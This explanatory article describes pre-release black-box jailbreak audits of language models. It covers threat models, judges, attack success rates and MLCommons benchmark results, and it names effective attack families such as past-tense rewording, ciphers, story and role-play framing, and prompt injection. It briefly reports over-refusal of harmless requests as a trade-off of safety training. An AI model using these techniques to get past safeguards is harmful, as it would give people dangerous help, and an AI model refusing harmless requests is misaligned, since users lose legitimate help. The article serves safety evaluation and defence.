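# Auditing an AI model's vulnerability before release with black-box access

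## What is a black-box vulnerability audit?

A black-box vulnerability audit measures how easily people could get an AI model to help with requests its developer meant it to refuse. The auditor can send the model text and read its replies, but can't see its internal workings. Most such audits concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to answer almost anything, then train them further to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a poisoning or a fraud. This further training doesn't always work, and a prompt that gets around it is usually called a jailbreak. An audit before release tries a planned set of these prompts while the developer can still change the model or withhold it.

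*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) shows the basic procedure. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, and it gave a harmful reply to one of them. They then had another language model rewrite each request in the past tense, so that a demand for instructions became a question about how people had done the thing before. GPT-4o gave harmful replies to 57 of the 100 requests after one rewriting, and to 88 when the researchers allowed 20 rewritings per request and counted a single harmful reply as a success.

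GPT-4o is an older model, but the general weakness persists in newer ones. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons, as exercises in literary or scholarly interpretation. They tested both versions on 31 frontier models from 11 providers. The models gave unsafe replies to 3.84% of the original prompts and about 55% of the rewritten ones.

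### The working parts

Each plain request in such a test is a *seed prompt*, which the target should refuse. A *transformation* is a rule or process that rewrites a prompt while keeping the same request. Putting the prompt in the past tense is one example. An audit normally applies many transformations, which together make up the *transformation set*. The set also includes leaving the prompt unchanged, so that the audit tests the plain version in the same way as the others.

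The *target system* includes the model, its settings and any filters around it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the settings as part of what the auditor tests: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), the randomness of the replies, and the limit on their length. Such details can change the result considerably. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) covers 21 pairings of a model with an attack, in which only the model's instructions varied, for example to make it act as a domain expert or adopt a casual tone. In 18 of the 21, at least one variation made the attack succeed more often than under the default.

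A *safeguard* is any training, filter or rule meant to stop the target system from giving harmful help. Developers often use several together. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried their rewording on OpenAI's o1 models, filters screened the requests before they reached the model. The filters blocked 78% of the present-tense requests on average and 27% of the past-tense ones, so the same change of tense weakened two different safeguards. *Vulnerability* is how easily the safeguards, taken together, fail when the form of a request changes.

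The *judge* decides which replies count as failures. It can be a person, but at scale it is nearly always a program, often another language model. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. The figure of 88 for GPT-4o came from a judge built on GPT-4. For the same attack, the figure was 65 with a judge built on Llama-3 70B and 73 with a simple rule-based check. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judging methods from earlier studies on 330 replies that people had already labelled, and found that accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. The least accurate method tended to count any cooperative-sounding reply as a successful attack, whether or not it contained what was requested. These were hard cases, since the study had removed the outright refusals that any judge can spot, but an audit's result depends on how such cases are judged.

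The main output is the *attack success rate* (ASR): the share of seed prompts for which the judge finds a harmful reply, under a stated rule for combining attempts. With one transformation and one attempt per seed prompt, the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues gives

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ seed prompts, $\tau$ the transformation, $L$ the target system with settings $\phi$, and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The judge compares the reply with the original $P_i$, not the rewritten prompt, because rewriting can make a prompt harmless, and a full answer to a harmless prompt is not a failure. ASR@N is the result when the auditor may try each seed prompt $N$ times and one success is enough. In the past-tense test, GPT-4o had an ASR@1 of 57% and an ASR@20 of 88%. *A Red-Team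 Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) instead divides successes by attempts, so a request that appears in several forms is counted several times.

The audit depends on a *threat model*, a statement of what counts as a harmful reply, what goals attackers have, and what means are available to them. The judge approximates the definition of a harmful reply, and the seed prompts are a sample of the attackers' goals. An auditor without a threat model can still report a percentage, but it will be unclear what that percentage measures.

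### Vulnerability, capability and baseline safety

An ASR doesn't measure how much damage the harmful replies could do. That depends on the model's *capability*, meaning what harm it could help with if it had no safeguards. A small model that answers every question about nerve agents but gets the chemistry wrong is very vulnerable but not very dangerous, while a model with expert knowledge might be dangerous even if its safeguards fail only once in a thousand attempts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* treats testing safeguards as a separate task from testing capabilities. The two properties are still related. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by 33.1% on average, but that of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by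 only 7.7%, so an attacker who gets past a capable model's safeguards can still use most of its capability.

Vulnerability also differs from *baseline safety*, which is how well the target system behaves on plain prompts. Ordinary safety scores report baseline safety. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured both by running 264 seed prompts on eight models, first as written and then after transformation, with the same judge throughout. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This difference of 7.57 percentage points is the benchmark's *Resilience Gap*, defined as the rate of non-violating replies to plain seed prompts minus the rate after transformation.

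The results by subject show that a model's safety on plain requests is only loosely related to its safety when the prompts change form. On violent crime, the models gave the fewest unsafe replies to plain requests (1.56%) but had the largest increase when the prompts changed form (15.11 points). On sexual content, they gave the most unsafe replies to plain requests (20.31%) and did slightly better when the prompts changed form. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that refuses nearly every plain request has more room to get worse. The percentages are rough, since the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of the harmful replies and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones when checked against human labels.

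Galisai and colleagues started from the same family of AILuminate prompts and found a gap of about 51 points. The two teams used different transformations, models, judges and methods of choosing seed prompts. Maple and colleagues kept only prompts that had drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 trial models, which probably accounts for some of their higher baseline. The gaps of 7 and 51 points therefore describe particular systems under particular tests, not the vulnerability of language models in general.

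A model can also achieve a low attack success rate (ASR) by refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a milder version of this when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the past-tense attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model refused 22% of a set of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. When refusals made up 2%, the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time. If an auditor reports the ASR without the refusal rate on harmless requests, a model that merely refuses more often can look more secure.

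### What the auditor can see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort auditors' access into levels, which the following table condenses.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to inputs of the auditor's choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated search guided by the replies |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Search guided by those probabilities |
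| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Attacks computed from gradients, study of internal mechanisms, further training that brings out dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, deployment details, the developer's own test results | Checks on data and method, better-aimed tests |

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it might write next. When a model refuses a request, an auditor who sees these probabilities as well as the reply can learn that it came close to answering. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, activations are the intermediate values the model computes for a given input, and gradients indicate how a small change to the input, weights or activations would change the output. Outside-the-box access does not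 necessarily include the other kinds of access, since an auditor may have detailed information about how a developer trained a model but no access to its weights.

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, the outside audits of leading proprietary models that they knew of had relied on black-box access, with at most a little documentation. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain why access is limited in this way. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and opening up models and datasets creates security and privacy risks. Auditors also have small budgets and limited technical staff, and querying a system is cheaper than examining its internals. Whether replies alone are enough for a serious audit is disputed, and even Cen and Alur, who favour black-box access, call it a minimum.

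Auditors can face obstacles even with black-box access. Maple and colleagues left proprietary models out of their benchmark because the providers' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing and because prompts sent to a provider's servers are no longer private. They instead tested models with openly available weights but still treated them as black boxes, which shows that auditors sometimes choose this method even when they have fuller access.

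That choice suits an audit before release. The system has no public users yet, so there is no record of misuse to study and the auditor has to create the situations of interest. Black-box access allows this because the auditor picks the inputs. The same test also works on different systems. Maple and colleagues put the same seed prompts to eight models from seven providers, with very different sizes and designs, and a developer who rebuilds a model from scratch can run last year's test on it unchanged. Cen and Alur add that a harmful reply is evidence of something the system did, whereas a document about its training leaves room for argument over what the system will do.

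That portability matters because a new model is not always more robust than earlier ones. Newer models generally resist attacks better, but they vary widely. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, the best newer model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.8% on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, while two other newer models, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B, still reached 63%. Robustness can also decline between versions of the same model. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a persuasion attack limited to a single attempt without feedback succeeded 0.42% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1. A developer who relied on the older model's result would have underestimated the newer model's ASR by a factor of 18.

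### Two older methods

The idea of testing a system by rewording its input is older than language models. Software engineers proposed *metamorphic testing* in the late 1990s for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. The tester checks that related inputs give properly related outputs. For example, a program that computes sines should return the same value for $x$ and for $\pi - x$. If it does not, the tester knows it has a bug without knowing the correct value.

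The past-tense test follows the same logic, since a model should refuse both versions of a request. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) define the ideal as two relations, which require a model's usefulness and harmfulness to each stay about the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Their experiments show that a model can stay useful while becoming more harmful. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash examples of an artificial, rule-based way of rewriting text, its scores on rewritten versions of three standard benchmarks fell by only 0 to 7.3 points, but its rate of harmful replies rose from 2.3% to 43.0%.

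Black-box audits also grew out of research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In the 2010s researchers found that tiny changes to a picture's pixels could make a classifier mislabel it. The first attacks used the classifier's gradients. From about 2016 researchers also developed attacks that didn't need gradients. They sent the classifier many slightly different pictures and used the returned scores to work out which pixels to alter. Later attacks used only the returned label. The attack success rate also comes from this research. Maple and colleagues note that researchers used it to measure such disturbances to neural networks before jailbreak researchers adopted it.

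A researcher who alters an image can cap how far each pixel may change and be fairly confident that a person would still see the same picture. Text has no comparable limit, because changing one word can turn a dangerous question into an innocent one, and a complete rewrite can leave the request unchanged. An auditor of language models therefore has to check separately that each transformed prompt still asks for the same thing.

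## How is an audit run when only the replies can be seen?

An auditor with black-box access controls only what goes into the target system, so much of the work happens before the first prompt is sent. The auditor writes a threat model, fixes the system's settings and chooses seed prompts. The auditor then sends the seeds as written in one round and transformed versions of them in a second. A judge labels the replies, and the auditor combines the labels into rates. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which Maple and colleagues published in October 2026, is a well-documented example, although it compares models that are already public.

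### Writing the threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model for jailbreaking as three components, $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$:

- $s$, the success criteria, takes a reply and a seed prompt and returns 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
- $\mathcal{D}$, the goal distribution, is a probability distribution over the harmful requests that attackers might make.
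- $\mathcal{C}$, the conditions, covers what attackers know, what resources they have and what limits they work under.

With one transformation and one attempt per request, the quantity the auditor wants is the probability that an attack on a randomly drawn goal succeeds:

$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P);\phi);P)=1\,\big]$$

Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly, so auditors estimate it with the attack success rate, which replaces $\mathcal{D}$ with a finite list of seed prompts and $s$ with a judge $J$. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well the prompts represent $\mathcal{D}$ and how closely $J$ matches $s$.

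An auditor can define success precisely and still learn nothing about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a reply as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". A more common problem is that researchers use the same name for different definitions. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks, and they attribute this partly to differences in definition. Some studies count any reply that doesn't refuse, while others require the reply to fulfil the harmful request.

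The choice of goals also changes the result. MLCommons covers 11 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and defamation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI (2026), considers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Those figures are useful to someone worried about mass-casualty weapons, but not to a company that wants to know whether its customer-service chatbot will write hate speech.

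The attacker in the MLCommons threat model sends a single message and can't follow it up. This restriction can greatly change the results. In a May 2026 report, Cisco tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations. GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 2.74% for single messages and 24.68% for conversations, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. The rate for Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 percentage points. Ranking these models by their single-message rates alone would give the wrong order for any product that lets people keep talking.

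### Fixing the settings and choosing the seeds

The auditor next fixes and records the model version and its settings. If either changes between the two rounds, that change could cause a difference in the replies that looks like an effect of the transformation. Auditors who reach a model through a hosting company don't fully control this step. Maple and colleagues selected ten systems hosted by Together AI, but the company changed its offering shortly afterwards and two of the systems never completed the evaluation.

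Seed prompts have to be requests that the system should refuse, and researchers often get this wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, for the prompts without a jailbreak. Those rates would be alarming if the prompts were dangerous, but some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two.

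Maple and colleagues chose their seeds from about 12,000 public AILuminate practice prompts, which they ran on 12 trial systems. They kept only prompts that had drawn at least two unsafe replies, which is some evidence that a prompt can elicit harmful content. From these, they took the 75 in each hazard category that the most systems had handled safely. This ranking ensures that most systems handle the seeds safely, so an attack can turn safe replies into unsafe ones. Two reviewers then picked 24 of each 75, preferring short, direct prompts that would be easy to transform, for a total of 264 seeds in 11 categories. They left out AILuminate's twelfth category, specialised advice, because its standard mainly requires a disclaimer, and someone using a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

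Because of this screening, the seeds are not a random sample of harmful requests. Requiring at least two unsafe replies tends to raise the baseline, but another effect may lower it. The practice prompts are public, and a model that saw them in training could look safer on the plain versions than it is, which would exaggerate the damage done by the transformations.

### Sending the prompts and judging the replies

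The auditor first sends every seed prompt unchanged to measure how often the model replies unsafely without an attack. In the MLCommons results, the attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies considerably for violent crime but, on average, not at all for sexual content. Without the baseline, the two categories would look much the same, because the transformed prompts drew unsafe replies 16.67% of the time for violent crime and 17.67% for sexual content.

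The auditor has to build the transformed prompts and check that they work as intended before sending them. Most published attacks have several adjustable settings. Maple and colleagues tested different settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, chose those with the highest success rates, and kept the development prompts out of the final test. Tuning an attack on the test prompts would have made it look stronger than it is. They also replaced incomplete or invalid transformations with prompts from another attack in the same category. MLCommons (2026) recommends making several variants of each attack and documenting how the auditor selected them, because one mechanism can take many surface forms.

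The models used to build the attacks should also stay out of the test, since the attacks may suit them unusually well. Maple and colleagues adopted this rule but found after the test that they had broken it. Qwen 2.5 7B had helped generate the prompts for one attack, had served as one of the three development models, and was also one of the eight systems under test. They kept it in and calculated how much the one attack could matter. Let $R$ be Qwen's unsafe-reply rate over all eleven attacks and $r$ its rate on the affected attack. If each attack supplies an equal share of the replies, removing that attack changes the overall rate to

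$$\frac{11R-r}{10}=R-\frac{r-R}{10}$$

Since $r$ can't exceed 1, the rate can fall by at most $(1-R)/10$. If $R$ were 30%, that would be seven points. Maple and colleagues say this would not change Qwen's grade, but the bound covers only the generated prompts, not any advantage the other attacks gained from tuning on Qwen.

Each prompt goes into a fresh conversation so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. The plain and transformed versions should get the same number of attempts. An auditor who gave the transformed prompts more attempts would credit the transformation with an effect that repetition alone can produce. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 prompts from the earlier comparison, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat with the randomness turned up, and collected 50 replies to each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as harmful. The earlier study had found 31%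 for the same model with one reply per prompt and a slightly different judge.

The judge then labels each reply by a written standard. In MLCommons v1.0 the judge is a group of language models that work in stages. They check for a refusal, decode any text in code or cipher, and score the reply from 0 to 2 on two scales. *Legitimization* is how far the reply presents the harmful act as acceptable, and *enablement* is how much practical help it gives. A score of 2 on either scale makes the reply unsafe, except that only enablement counts for privacy and sexual content. The scales are separate because a reply can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it.

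An auditor also needs to check the judge's reliability on each kind of attack. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) published no robustness results in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, the previous version of the MLCommons method, because they had not measured the judge's reliability separately for different attacks. They couldn't tell whether an apparent failure came from the model or from the judge. MLCommons implemented twelve attacks for v1.0 but dropped one from the results after finding that the judge could not assess it properly.

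Finally, the auditor decides how much each attack counts and combines the labels. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, applied every attack to every seed and gave all the attacks equal weight. Two attacks had a large effect on the 39 text models they tested, while the weakest had almost none. Under equal weighting, adding weak attacks lowers the average even though no model has become safer. An overall figure therefore needs to be accompanied by a breakdown by type of attack.

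### The paired design and the Resilience Gap

The auditor sends each seed request to the system in both its original and transformed forms, keeping the settings, judge and scoring rules the same. The transformation is then the main difference between the two rounds. If the transformed prompts came from a different collection, a higher rate of unsafe replies might only mean that those requests were harder to recognise as harmful.

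Goel and colleagues introduced the Resilience Gap to summarise the comparison. In symbols, with $\mathrm{NVR}$ for the rate of non-violating replies, it is

$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

A positive gap means that the system gave more unsafe replies after transformation, and a negative gap means that it gave fewer. Because the replies come in pairs, one can also write the gap as the difference between two kinds of change:

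$$\mathrm{RG}=\Pr(\text{safe}\to\text{unsafe})-\Pr(\text{unsafe}\to\text{safe})$$

Suppose that, out of a hundred replies, a transformation turns ten safe ones unsafe and ten unsafe ones safe. The gap is zero, but an attacker has gained ten harmful replies and can still get the other ten with the plain prompts. Goel and colleagues therefore suggest reporting changes in both directions, which shows whether a small gap comes from stable behaviour or from shifts that cancel out.

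Pairing cannot remove an error that affects only one of the rounds. For instance, if the judge makes more mistakes on replies to transformed prompts, the extra mistakes affect the gap.

### What MLCommons found

Maple and colleagues chose the most downloaded chat models with openly available weights, taking at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Three of the final eight have up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model): Google's Gemma 3N E4B, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

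The overall gap was 7.57 points, but the three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems count equally, the five larger ones must average about zero. This suggests that large models resist these attacks and small ones don't, but Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary. Only three small models were tested, and one of them was the Qwen model that had helped to build an attack. Two of the three models used for tuning were also small, which may have favoured attacks that work on small models.

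The overall gap was also much lower than the 19.81 points in v0.5. MLCommons had changed the models, seeds, attacks and judge, so the drop isn't evidence that models became safer in the year between the two versions. The smaller systems' gap in v1.0 is close to the v0.5 figure.

The results by hazard category follow in percent, with the gap in percentage points. The hazards that the systems handled best on plain prompts come first.

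| Hazard | Unsafe, plain prompts | Unsafe, transformed prompts | Resilience Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
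| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| Overall | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

The categories differ by almost 19 points on plain prompts but by only eight after transformation. Maple and colleagues argue that the attacks disguise a request so that the system no longer recognises it, which does the most damage where refusals had been most reliable. The v0.5 results fit this explanation. Models handled hate best on plain prompts, and it had the largest drop. Violent crime started lower and dropped by about the average amount, while sexual content had the worst baseline and the smallest drop. So the size of the drop seems to depend more on how well a system handles plain prompts than on the subject.

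Small differences between categories mean little. Each baseline figure in the table comes from 192 replies (24 seeds on each of eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three replies. The negative gap for sexual content is about five replies in 192, which chance could easily produce, whereas the gap for violent crimes is about 29.

The type of attack made a larger difference. Role-play and templates, which put the request inside a story, a persona or a ready-made frame, drew unsafe replies 35.7% of the time. Wrappers and schemas, which ask for the answer in a structured format, drew them 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules, and two categories of small wording changes drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, only slightly above the 11.08% for plain prompts. Maple and colleagues infer that giving the system an apparently legitimate reason or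 a format to fill in works better than disguising the text. That is plausible, but the twelve attacks were spread over eight categories, so most categories had only one or two, and a category's score may reflect the particular attack chosen.

### Negative gaps

Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies to the transformed prompts than to the plain ones. GPT-OSS 120B gave slightly more, with a gap of 3.3 points. In v0.5, none of the 39 text models was safer under attack overall, although nearly every attack made at least one of them safer.

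A negative gap might mean that the safeguards are good at spotting jailbreaks. Developers can train a model to refuse prompts that look like known attacks, and such a model could refuse a disguised request more reliably than the plain one. Maple and colleagues point out that it might then also refuse a harmless request in the same disguise. Other explanations they consider are that the system didn't understand the transformed prompt, or that the judge didn't understand a disguised reply. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. This matters for a decision about release, because a model that spots familiar attacks may still fail against an unfamiliar one, and if the model just didn't understand the prompt, a successor that can follow the instructions may be vulnerable.

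A negative gap can result from a poor baseline rather than a low rate of harm, so an auditor has to report both rates along with the difference. MLCommons also grades each system by dividing its unsafe-reply rate by that of a fixed reference system. For example, a system earns "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the reference rate and "Poor" if it is three times the reference rate or more. MLCommons grades the plain and transformed rounds separately on the same scale, which keeps a weak baseline visible.

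### Why MLCommons withholds its attacks

MLCommons publishes its attack categories, its scoring rules and its judge's measured error rates. It withholds the identities of the attacks, the transformed prompts, the code, and the judge's models and instructions. It also withholds each system's results by hazard, because it can't yet give them reliable margins of error.

One reason to withhold the prompts and the judge is that a working set of jailbreaks would save attackers effort, and nobody can centrally repair a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Developers could also train their models to refuse the published prompts, or tune them to score well with the published judge, without making the models more robust. Goel and colleagues went further in v0.5 and declined to name the papers from which they had taken the attacks.

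This secrecy makes the results hard to check. An outside researcher can't rerun the test, confirm that the transformed prompts still make the original requests, or find out whether a surprising score came from one badly built attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists withheld prompts among the reasons much jailbreak research can't be reproduced, and its own benchmark is open source. Publishing a benchmark makes errors easier to find, but it also gives developers a fixed target to train against.

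As a compromise, MLCommons keeps the full records and lets authorised auditors and researchers inspect them under controlled conditions. So far, that has included a review of the attack code by one member organisation. This is a much weaker check than letting anyone repeat the experiment, and most readers have to take the attacks on trust. The problem is smaller in a private audit before release, where the auditor can give the developer the exact prompts and replies without publishing them. Goel and colleagues similarly described their attacks in private to the owners of the systems they had tested.

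## Which transformations belong in the test set?

A transformation is a map $\tau$ that turns a prompt $P$ into another prompt, $P'=\tau(P)$. A transformation set is

$$\mathcal{T}=\{\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots,\tau_K\},\qquad \tau_1(P)=P$$

The first member, the identity, leaves the prompt unchanged and supplies the baseline. With $n$ seed prompts, the set yields $nK$ test prompts.

Some transformations are fixed rules, such as swapping each letter for another, and give the same output every time. Many others rewrite the text with a language model, so their output varies. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats such a transformation as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the rewriting model, its instructions and its settings. Auditors should save the text that these transformations produce, since running them again would produce a different test.

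*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) puts the number of possible 50-token texts at about $10^{250}$, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so sampling rewritings at random would be hopeless. The auditor has to choose which transformations to test, and that choice can make the same model look either safe or very vulnerable.

### Five criteria

An audit should estimate how often the attackers in the threat model would get the harmful help they want. Each criterion below guards against one kind of error in that estimate.

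A transformed prompt has to make the same request as the seed. If the transformation follows a reversible rule, the auditor can decode the result and compare it with the original. Otherwise, a person or another model has to compare the two. Bugnot and colleagues illustrate paraphrasing with a request for a program that locks files until someone enters a passkey, which describes ordinary security software as well as ransomware. Even if the judge compares each reply with the original request, a prompt whose meaning has changed this way counts as a failed attack, which makes the target look safer than it is.

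The target also has to be able to read the transformed prompt. When Li and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 mini harmful requests in a letter-substitution cipher, it gave no harmful replies. But it also got every ordinary test question written in that cipher wrong, so its perfect safety score is not evidence of good safeguards.

A transformation belongs in the test set only if the attackers in the threat model could use it. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, took most of their 100 attack prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, where anyone could find them. Other attacks take money or skill, as the cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* show. An attack that costs thousands of dollars is realistic for an organised group but not for a casual attacker, so the same transformation can belong in one audit and not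 in another.

The set should cover different mechanisms, because ten versions of the same role-play mostly test the same weakness. The number of prompts is a poor measure of this coverage. Damianakis and Psounis sorted the attack templates in 14 public datasets by which of six mechanisms they use. The largest benchmark had 2,000 templates but made significant use of only two mechanisms, while one with 20 templates used all six.

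Finally, the auditor should keep some of the transformations secret from the developer, so that the developer can't train the model on them. This is in tension with the requirement that real attackers could use the transformations, because the attacks that most people can find are also the ones that developers know best. An audit therefore needs both public and unpublished transformations, and should report the results for each separately.

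### A stricter definition for experiments

Li and colleagues use a narrower definition of a transformation that preserves meaning. They require three properties:

- **Invertible.** A reverse rule recovers the original exactly, so that $T^{-1}(T(x))=x$ for every text $x$.
- **Outside ordinary language.** The result doesn't look like a paraphrase, a change of style or a conventional cipher.
- **Simple and deterministic.** A fixed rule applies throughout the text, with limited work per token and no puzzle to solve.

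These properties suit their question, which is whether safety training carries over to a form of text the model hasn't seen. They can decode the replies and judge them in plain English because the transformation is invertible. If the text were ordinary language, the model might refuse because it had met something similar in safety training. If the rule were hard to follow, a change in behaviour could come from the difficulty of reading the text. Their main transformation replaces each letter with another, which is a very old kind of cipher, so only the particular substitution can be new. But the effect didn't depend on that one rule. On Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful replies rose by 64.0 percentage points with single letters, 68.7 with groups of letters and 55.7 with substitutes of varying length.

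These requirements are too strict for a realistic audit. Putting a request in the past tense fails all three, because nobody can recover the exact original wording, the result is ordinary English, and a language model may word it differently each time. Yet this attack worked very well on GPT-4o, and an auditor who tested only transformations that met the strict definition would miss it.

Li and colleagues' ciphers also need preparation that many attackers wouldn't manage. Llama 3 8B first had to learn the cipher from about 33 million tokens of further training, which black-box access doesn't allow. Commercial models could learn it from examples in the prompt, which any determined user can supply. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate of harmful replies then rose from 0% to 12.0%, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose by more than 40 percentage points. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to this controlled setting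 and don't present the rates as forecasts of what users will do.

### The main families

Auditors can group transformations into families by what they change in the input. Bugnot and colleagues tested 12 simple transformations separately on 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful prompts. Their results allow a rough comparison between families. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across their three target models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model.

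| What changes | How | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Extra symbols, misspellings | 0.0–0.4 |
| Wording | Paraphrase, change of tense | 0.2–2.9 (paraphrase) |
| Language | Translation | 4.4–24.4 |
| Encoding | A cipher or code replaces the text | 0.4–17.6 |
| Framing or role | A story, a persona, a hypothetical case | 46.6–69.9 (story), 1.7–8.3 (persona) |
| Surrounding format | A fixed opening or structure for the reply | 1.7–15.5 (sentence to complete) |
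| Spread over turns | The request builds up over several messages | Not tested |

These models are old and the rates would differ on current ones, but the wide variation within each family of transformations is a more lasting finding. A story and a persona both change the framing, but the story worked at least seven times as often on every model. Paraphrasing and switching to the past tense both change only the wording, but paraphrasing almost never worked in this test, while the past tense worked on most requests to GPT-4o in another study. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between 3% and 57%. So an auditor who tries one weak paraphrase hasn't shown that the model resists changes of wording.

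### Two ways to classify attacks

A taxonomy helps an auditor notice what a test set leaves out. MLCommons sorts jailbreaks into four broad families by how they work, and uses the taxonomy to decide which attacks to include and how many prompts each type should get. Its fixed classification rules are meant to ensure that different people classify an attack the same way.

PIAtlas, the taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, covers *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text that overrides an application's instructions. The text can come from the user or from something the model reads, such as an email. Jailbreaks, which attack the model's own safety training, overlap with prompt injection, but PIAtlas excludes datasets devoted to them. It divides what an attacker can change about a text, while keeping its request fixed, into six parts. The table shows how often attacks changed each part in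 4,663 templates from benchmarks and in a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to trick a simulated email assistant protected by several defences.

| PIAtlas class | Part of the text it changes | Benchmarks (%) | Competition (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | 35 | 76 |
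| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | 5 | 69 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | 29 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | The situation or role | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | 8 | 12 |

People facing a live defence disguised their text far more often than benchmark designers did, which is a good reason not to copy the mix of attacks from existing benchmarks. But the competition data covers everything people tried, whether or not it worked, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this and one other competition succeeded. Attackers of an email assistant may also behave differently from people who want a chatbot to explain a crime.

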